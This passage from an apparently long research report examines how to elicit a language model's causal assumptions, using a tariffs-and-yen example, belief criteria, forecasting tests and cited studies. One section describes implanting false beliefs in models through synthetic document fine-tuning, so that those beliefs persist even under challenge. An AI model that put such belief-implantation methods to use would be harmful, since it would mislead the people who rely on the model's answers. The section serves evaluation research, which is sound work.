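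For the yen experiment, this means writing perhaps ten versions of each prompt and sampling ten documents from each version. If rewording alone moves the share of documents that include investment by 15 points, a 15-point difference between the two sets would mean little.

### Changing a document halfway through

The researcher could change the text instead of the prompt. They would cut a document off after the view of tariffs is stated but before the yen is mentioned, add a sentence stating either that the yen has weakened or that it hasn't, and have the model continue each version several times.

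In this design, the added sentence can't change whether the document includes tariffs, because that passage is already written. Both sets of continuations also share the same opening, so a trade-war frame can't make them differ. The researcher can compare the effect of a weak yen in documents with and without tariffs.

The design also has drawbacks. The model may still treat the sentence as evidence about things the opening leaves out, such as interest rates. If the sentence fits badly with the opening, the model may explain it away or change the subject. The researcher also learns only about events that come later in the text. The design would be good for checking a few important links, but it is a clumsy way to draw a graph of 30 events.

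### Whether models separate observing from intervening

Models can often reason correctly about an intervention when the question mentions it. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described small causal graphs in words, stated that someone had set one variable, and asked which causal relations remained. Depending on the graph and the variable, GPT-4-turbo was right 93% to 100% of the time and LLaMA-2 was right 16% to 69% of the time.

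More recent results are uneven. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) generated new questions in the style of CLadder, a benchmark that gives a causal story with numbers and asks a yes-or-no question about it. GPT-5.2, no longer among the newest models, correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the average effect of setting a variable, a standard type of question about interventions. It was much less reliable on questions about what an observation implies, scoring 66.6% on correlation and 50.7% on colliders, which is close to guessing.

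Some of this skill depends on familiar subject matter. *Caliper* (2026) found that replacing variable names with anonymous labels lowered accuracy on intervention questions by an average of 7.6 points across five models. This dependence is less worrying here than in a test of pure reasoning, because the trade official wants to know what the model assumes specifically about the yen.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) suggests that models may have trouble with long documents. Xun trained small models from scratch on invented worlds in which two variables are negatively correlated even though one raises the other. When the context contained only the results of interventions, the model got the direction of the effect right in 41 of 50 worlds. With only observations, it was right in 7 and gave the opposite direction in 29. With both, it was right in 18 and gave the opposite direction in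 19. Removing the observations from a mixed context restored most of the lost ability, so the model had learned to use the interventions but tended to follow the observations when both were present.

These models had about 26 million parameters and worked with numbers, so the result may not carry over to a large model that writes about trade. But a trade analysis is full of familiar associations, and a single sentence about a coin toss might not outweigh them. The share of documents with earlier tariffs shows how the model treated the yen's fall in this experiment, so the researcher doesn't have to settle the general question.

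### Implanted beliefs as a benchmark

Researchers could test all these methods on a model trained to make a particular causal assumption. Someone who doesn't know the assumption would then try to identify it from the model's ordinary analyses.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume some claim is true, and researchers train the target model on them. Anthropic uses this technique to align its Claude models, with documents that fit the behaviour it wants.

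Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how widely such beliefs affect a model's answers and whether models keep them when challenged. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model trained on it used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the belief also affected its answers to questions about commercial bakery safety that never mentioned the claim. The trained models usually kept their implanted beliefs when a prompt warned that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against the beliefs for four turns. Merely asserting a claim in the prompt produced similar behaviour at first, but the model gave up the belief when challenged in the same ways.

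The technique worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found a pattern in a model's internal states that separated most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones.

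*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that researchers can't assume a model believes what they tried to implant, since it may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on political conversations shifted less on questions further from the training material. A causal belief might similarly show up in a model's direct answers but hardly affect the analysis it writes of trade policy.

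No published study appears to have run the blind test on causality elicitation. Slocum and colleagues probably came closest when they asked about the consequences of a claim without mentioning the claim. They showed that an implanted belief can influence answers to indirect questions, but they knew what they were looking for and didn't try to recover a graph.

The choice of controls would matter most. Suppose the implanted belief is that a weaker yen leads Washington to tighten export controls. The training documents would mention both events together thousands of times, so the model might do the same in its analyses whether or not it had absorbed the causal claim. The test therefore needs at least three copies of the model:

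| Training documents | What a successful procedure should find |
|---|---|
| A weaker yen leads to tighter export controls | An arrow from the yen to export controls |
| Tighter export controls lead to a weaker yen | An arrow from export controls to the yen |
| Both events come up together just as often, but neither affects the other | No link |

Kameyama and colleagues' procedure would probably struggle to tell these copies apart, because its table records only which events a document mentions. If it drew the same line for all three, it would be detecting what the training documents discussed, not what they claimed. The experiment with two sets of analyses would have a better chance, because it records what happens in each scenario. Direct questions might separate the copies most easily.

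Before the blind test, the researchers should check that each belief took hold, using questions like those of Slocum and colleagues, because otherwise a failure could be due to the training. They should also check how often each copy mentions the two events. If a copy mentioned the yen in every analysis, the procedure couldn't find any link to it. Slocum and colleagues found that the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions unless they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document.

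The experiment would need modest resources. *Propensities Please* (2026) implants one or two facts with about 1,000 documents (two million tokens) and reports good recall after about half that amount. Training three copies of the model on each of ten beliefs would take about 60 million tokens, and each of the 30 copies would then write 100 analyses.

Implanting ten beliefs would also guard against luck. At the 0.1 level, each pair has a one-in-ten chance of showing a false link, so finding a single implanted link would prove little. Finding at least five out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 600 attempts, so it would be stronger evidence, provided that the procedure found no link in the copies whose training documents denied it.

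## From recovered graph to the model's beliefs, and from beliefs to the world

Suppose PC draws an arrow from new American tariffs to a weak yen. A trade official might conclude that the model believes tariffs weaken the yen, and then that they really do. A blind test with implanted beliefs would show how well the procedure detects what a model believes, but researchers would first need to agree on what counts as a belief. Evidence about whether tariffs actually weaken the yen has to come from outside the model.

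### What counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the model's beliefs are mostly true on subjects where it ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the beliefs fit together, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the model's beliefs works across different subjects.
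- Use: the model relies on the beliefs in producing its output.

They wrote these criteria for patterns inside the network because they doubt that behaviour alone reveals stable beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't be paid for winning. Still, an auditor who can only send prompts can apply many of the criteria to a model's answers. If a model believes that tariffs weaken the yen, it should give an equivalent answer when asked whether tariffs make the dollar rise against the yen. Its forecasts for the yen should also change when the tariffs do.

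Accuracy is the least useful criterion here because Herrmann and Levinstein apply it only to settled facts, not to disputed claims such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. A model can therefore believe what it says about tariffs and the yen even if it is wrong.

They also warn against relying on one criterion. In earlier work, they tested a program that other researchers had trained to tell from a model's internal state whether a sentence was true. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when they added sentences containing "not". Coherence isn't enough on its own either, because a model that tracked what most Westerners believe would be about as consistent as one that tracked the truth. A model could also consistently report what economists tend to say about tariffs without using any of it in a forecast, so use is the criterion that matters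 most to the official.

### The "causal parrots" argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models cannot be causal, and that when they answer a causal question correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text.

Zečević and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. A scientist could work out from measurements at many heights that higher altitude causes lower temperatures. A language model doesn't need the measurements, because it can learn the conclusion from Wikipedia. Measurements alone generally can't settle what an intervention would do, but a collection of text can, because some of its sentences describe the effects of interventions. Zečević and colleagues call such a source a "meta" causal model, because its ordinary output contains the answers to questions about interventions in some other system. They conjecture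 that a language model gets a causal question right only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error.

To prove this, someone would have to identify the process that produced the causal statements in the training data, and show that the correct answers were also the best ones for reducing training error. Zečević and colleagues consider both steps nearly infeasible, so they tested only how well models answer. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. With worked examples in the prompt, it answered all 20 correctly. GPT-4 needed no examples, though it may have seen the questions in training. When the researchers asked GPT-3 about pairs of variables from known causal graphs, the graph they recovered changed a good deal with the wording of the question, which shows poor coherence,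 though GPT-3 is now a very old model.

Even if the conjecture is right, it only explains where a model's causal statements come from, and the official needs to know how the model uses them. A junior economist who learned from a textbook that tariffs weaken the yen, and who uses this in every forecast, believes it even if she has never looked at exchange rates. A parrot that used its causal statements this way would also have assumptions worth mapping. Causality elicitation would have a serious problem if models recited causal statements that had no effect on their forecasts, but Zečević and colleagues did not test for that.

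### Can predicting text produce a causal model?

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether a network can go beyond recitation, using text from causal systems they had designed. Each system has four variables, which follow the rule

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summed over the variables i that come before j

where Uⱼ is random noise. There are ten weights, and each is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. The researchers wrote two kinds of text in an invented notation. One recorded noisy measurements, often after an intervention. The other answered counterfactual questions, about what a variable would have been if someone had set another one differently. They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next token. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained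 measurements but no counterfactual answers.

The network could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always giving the average answer, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte could also read many of the weights from the network's internal activity with above-chance accuracy. In one example, they altered that activity so that a weight read as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to the correct ones for the altered system. This is good evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

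The result contradicts the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a causal model, but it doesn't show that a large model has a causal model of the Japanese economy. The invented text labelled every system and marked every intervention with a special token, and it included worked answers for more than 58,000 systems. Articles about trade don't have these labels, markers or worked answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte describe their systems as a toy setting.

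Pietsch (2026) argues on philosophical grounds in *Words as Difference Makers* that ordinary training resembles experimentation. A model predicts a hidden token, and a program adjusts the model according to its error. Across billions of passages, some words in the context change while others stay the same, so the model can learn which words make a difference to the hidden token. Pietsch connects this to the method of difference, which finds causes by comparing cases that differ in one circumstance.

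The weak point is that a word can affect which word comes next even if the thing it names doesn't affect the economy. "Tariffs" might make "yen" more likely because tariffs weaken the yen, or because the same journalists cover both. Journalists also don't vary some factors and hold others fixed, as an experimenter would. Pietsch accepts part of this, and says that the learned structure matches the world if the training texts are adequately chosen, but the official has no way to check whether they were.

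### When a model judges its own writing

If a model believes the causal claims it writes, it should usually agree with them when it reads them back. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuance Matters*, tested 21 models on something close to this, which they call causal epistemic consistency. For each of 1,970 cause-effect pairs, they gave the model one fact that would strengthen the causal link and one that would weaken it. For the claim that tariffs weaken the yen, a supporting fact might be that Japan's central bank is keeping interest rates low, and an opposing fact might be that it is raising them sharply. The model wrote two stronger and two weaker versions of each fact, then ranked all ten facts by their effect on the link.

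The better models were good at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-4o ranked a supporting fact above an opposing one in 96% of comparisons, where a random order would manage 50%. They were worse at judging strength, which the researchers measured with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Among supporting facts, GPT-4o scored 0.317, so its ranking matched the order it had written them in for about 66% of pairs. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.61, or about 80% of pairs. Several of the smallest models did no better than chance, and within each family the larger models were generally more consistent.

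These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. A mismatch can also arise when a model asked to write a weaker fact writes a stronger one, in which case its later ranking may be sound. But the results suggest that an official could trust a model's judgment of whether something helps or hinders an effect more than its judgment of how strong the influence is.

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports a wider gap. A model simulated people in a scenario and wrote the consequences of their actions. When it later rated how well those consequences fitted the scenario and the characters' beliefs, the highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5. The model's ratings were closer to people's judgements than its writing was. If the same happens with trade analyses, the documents sampled for causality elicitation could contain causal links that the model would reject if it reread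 them.

It would then be unclear which answer to treat as the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a purely conversational model has no actions apart from its words, so when it contradicts itself, there is no obvious way to tell what it believes. With a person, we would look at what they did. The closest equivalent for a model is to give it decisions to make and see which of its statements predict its choices.

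### Testing a link against forecasts and advice

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They gave models 500 cases for each of three problems: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. The models answered 16 separate questions about each case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

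If a model has a belief about a case, one number should predict all its answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and for yes-or-no decisions they assume

log odds of yes to question j = αⱼ + βⱼ × log odds of z

with βⱼ above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to need a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest model.

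This is some of the best evidence that current models have something that works like belief. It also suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic about bets, which were informative even though no model gets paid. However, Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about questions with two possible answers, not causal links or long documents. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call z a belief.

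The official could adapt their method to the arrow from tariffs to the yen. A researcher would write 50 short scenarios in two versions, one where a coin toss brings in new tariffs and one where it doesn't. In separate conversations, the model would estimate the probability that the yen falls by 5% within six months, decide whether to accept a bet on it, and advise a Japanese importer whether to buy dollars now. The researcher would never ask the model whether tariffs affect the yen.

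Suppose the model gives the yen a 40% chance of falling with the tariffs and a 25% chance without them. A bet that wins two points if the yen falls and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. The model should then accept the bet only in the version with tariffs, and be more inclined in that version to tell the importer to buy dollars. If all three answers change in this way, the model relies on the link. If it gives different probabilities but the same advice either way, the link has little practical effect.

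To test the whole graph, the researcher would repeat this for perhaps 20 pairs of events that PC connected and 20 that it didn't. If forecasts shift by an average of 12 points for the connected pairs and 11 for the others, the researcher can learn almost nothing from PC's lines about what the model relies on. With three questions for every scenario, the full test would take 40 × 50 × 2 × 3 = 12,000 short answers.

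The researcher should also ask each question several times. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case before giving a probability, and about half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write. A model may therefore have no single belief about tariffs and the yen. Its belief could be strong in a document framed around a trade war and weak in one about company strategy.

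### A false link can be a correct finding

If these tests show that the model relies on the arrow from tariffs to the yen, the arrow is a correct finding about the model even if tariffs don't actually affect the yen. Likewise, a procedure that recovered the implanted false belief about baking temperatures would have worked perfectly.

An arrow can also be right about the economy but wrong about the model. Tariffs might really weaken the yen, while PC drew the arrow only because both events come up in documents with the same frame, and the model's forecasts don't depend on it. Economic data would still support the arrow. The expert review and external data that Kameyama and colleagues call for can check claims about the economy, but not whether the graph describes the model.

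### Repetition in the training text

A model's beliefs about cause and effect depend partly on how often the corresponding claims appear in its training text. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied this using the models OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is public. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and the reverse appears 99 times. Across the relations they searched for, correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. Both models were generally more accurate about relations that appeared more often in their training text.

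Common relations may also just be easier, so the researchers made up 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations into ordinary documents and trained OLMo further on those documents. Its accuracy rose as the number of statements of each relation went from 0 to 10, 100 and 1,000. In another version, every relation was stated 1,000 times and the researchers added statements denying it. The more denials they added, the less often the model answered that the relation held.

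Blaonges don't exist, so the model's confidence came from repetition alone. Repetition is a reasonable guide to truth for everyday facts, as the ratio of 12 to 1 suggests, but a worse one for disputed economics, where a popular argument can appear thousands of times and still be wrong. Feng and colleagues note that they mostly studied common-sense relations and that their findings might not apply to more complex ones.

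They also found that answers depend heavily on context. GPT-4o agreed with 87% of one set of 100 relations when the question gave no context, 96% when it described circumstances that favour the relation, and 35% when it described circumstances that work against it. An arrow from tariffs to the yen leaves out such circumstances, so before checking it against economic data, the official would need to know when the model predicts the effect, for example only while Japanese interest rates stay low.

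### Why agreement with published reports is weak evidence

The Japanese graph's agreement with published reports is little evidence that the graph is correct. Suppose economists publish an argument with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Finding the argument in print then doubles the odds that it is true. Suppose also that a model trained on this literature repeats a published argument 90% of the time, whether or not the argument is true. Seeing the model repeat it then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged.

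A second economist who studied the question using different data would add evidence. If that economist had a 0.6 probability of reaching the same conclusion when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, their agreement would double the odds again. A model could in principle add evidence too, by combining facts that nobody had put together, but the Japanese study contains no evidence that the model did this.

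It doesn't help much if the two Japanese reports appeared after the model's training ended, because they could be based on older articles that the model also learned from. Kameyama and colleagues also mention only reports that agree with the graph. A fairer search would look just as hard for reports that contradict each mechanism or support mechanisms that the graph leaves out.

With an open model such as OLMo, a researcher could count how often each argument appears in the training text. The search would have to use exact phrases, because a search by meaning would barely separate a claim from its reverse. Feng and colleagues found that the embeddings of "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" have a similarity of 0.99.

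### Should models decide causal questions?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model should have no say in whether a causal link exists or which way it points. One reason it gives is that models predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable only from its direct causes. In the paper's example, rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing about the rain doesn't help predict how people walk, but a model writing about the walking still takes the word "rain" into account.

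This argument doesn't work. A model can read the word "rain" and still give the words that follow the same probabilities it would have given without it. Any probability distribution, including one that comes from a causal graph, can be written as a series of predictions in word order. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network also predicted tokens in order, and it learned to answer counterfactual questions.

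Their argument about reliability is much better. Some researchers combine a model's opinions with data by adding two scores for each candidate graph G:

total score = score from the data + score from the model's opinions

Suppose the data favour leaving out an arrow by 2 points, but the program adds 5 points because the model proposed it. The program then includes the arrow on the strength of the model's proposal, which the researchers would describe as background knowledge. Wu and colleagues point out that the two scores are often on different scales, so either can accidentally outweigh the other. They recommend using the model's suggestions to guide the search and scoring graphs on the data alone. In their experiments, this approach found better graphs than traditional methods and earlier methods that used language models.

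The claim that models can't identify causes at all now looks too strong. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad and Obeid Guzman, 2026) reports that language models, working from only two sequences of events, outperformed standard causal discovery algorithms on several time-series datasets. But a method that does better on average can still be wrong about a particular case, such as tariffs and the yen, so the rule against letting a model settle the matter by itself still makes sense.

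The rule also allows unverified hypotheses. *CSQL* (2026) describes a system that turns documents into a database of causal claims. The system uses language models only as "hypothesis generators", and ordinary programs handle every later step, so others can audit and repeat the analysis. A hypothesis map like that of Kameyama and colleagues can save an economist time even if most of its arrows are wrong. If 6 of 20 arrows on the map are true, compared with 1 of 20 pairs picked at random, the economist finds six times as many real links for the same work.

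### Checking a link against the world

Expert review is the easiest check, but it needs controls because people readily accept a fluent causal story. A researcher could write 20 arrows from the graph as plain sentences and mix them with 20 decoys. Some decoys would connect events that PC left unconnected, and others would reverse an arrow, though no expert would see both versions of the same arrow. The experts would then mark the sentences they found plausible, without knowing which came from the graph. If they accept 14 of the real arrows and 13 of the decoys, their approval is very weak evidence for the graph. If they accept 14 and 5, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 reviews. Even then, the experts have probably read much of the same literature that the model learned from, so their approval shows that an arrow is plausible but doesn't establish that it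 is true.

Time-series data are more independent of that literature. A researcher could test whether the yen falls more after tariff announcements than at other times, allowing for changes in interest rates. Because currency traders react to announcements and even to rumours, the yen might fall before a tariff takes effect, and a careless analyst using monthly data would conclude that a weak yen leads to tariffs. A worsening political dispute, or something else, could also cause both.

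A natural experiment can deal with that problem. This is a situation in which some outside event decides who is affected, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an American court strikes down the tariff on one type of car part because of a drafting error. Over the next year, Japanese makers of that part cut their planned American investment from $10 billion to $6 billion, while makers of parts that still face tariffs cut theirs from $10 billion to $9 billion. The estimated effect of removing the tariff is

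(6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −$3 billion

which would support an arrow from tariffs to investment. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed their plans by the same amount if the court had done nothing. The researcher could check whether their investment had moved together in earlier years.

The model can't have read about outcomes that came after its training, which makes them useful for testing its forecasts. For each new tariff announcement, the researcher could ask the model for the probability that the yen falls over the next month, once with the announcement in the prompt and once without it. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the yen falls and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts are 0.7 with the announcement and 0.5 without. The squared errors are then 0.09 and 0.25 when the yen falls, and 0.49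 and 0.25 when it doesn't, so the forecasts with the announcement are better on average only if the yen falls more than 60% of the time. Better forecasts with the announcement would show that tariff announcements help to predict the yen, but a natural experiment would give better evidence that they cause it to fall.

The researcher could avoid waiting years for enough announcements by using an older model without web access. The training data of the unnamed model in the Japanese study seem to end before April 2025, so more than a year of later trade news is already available.
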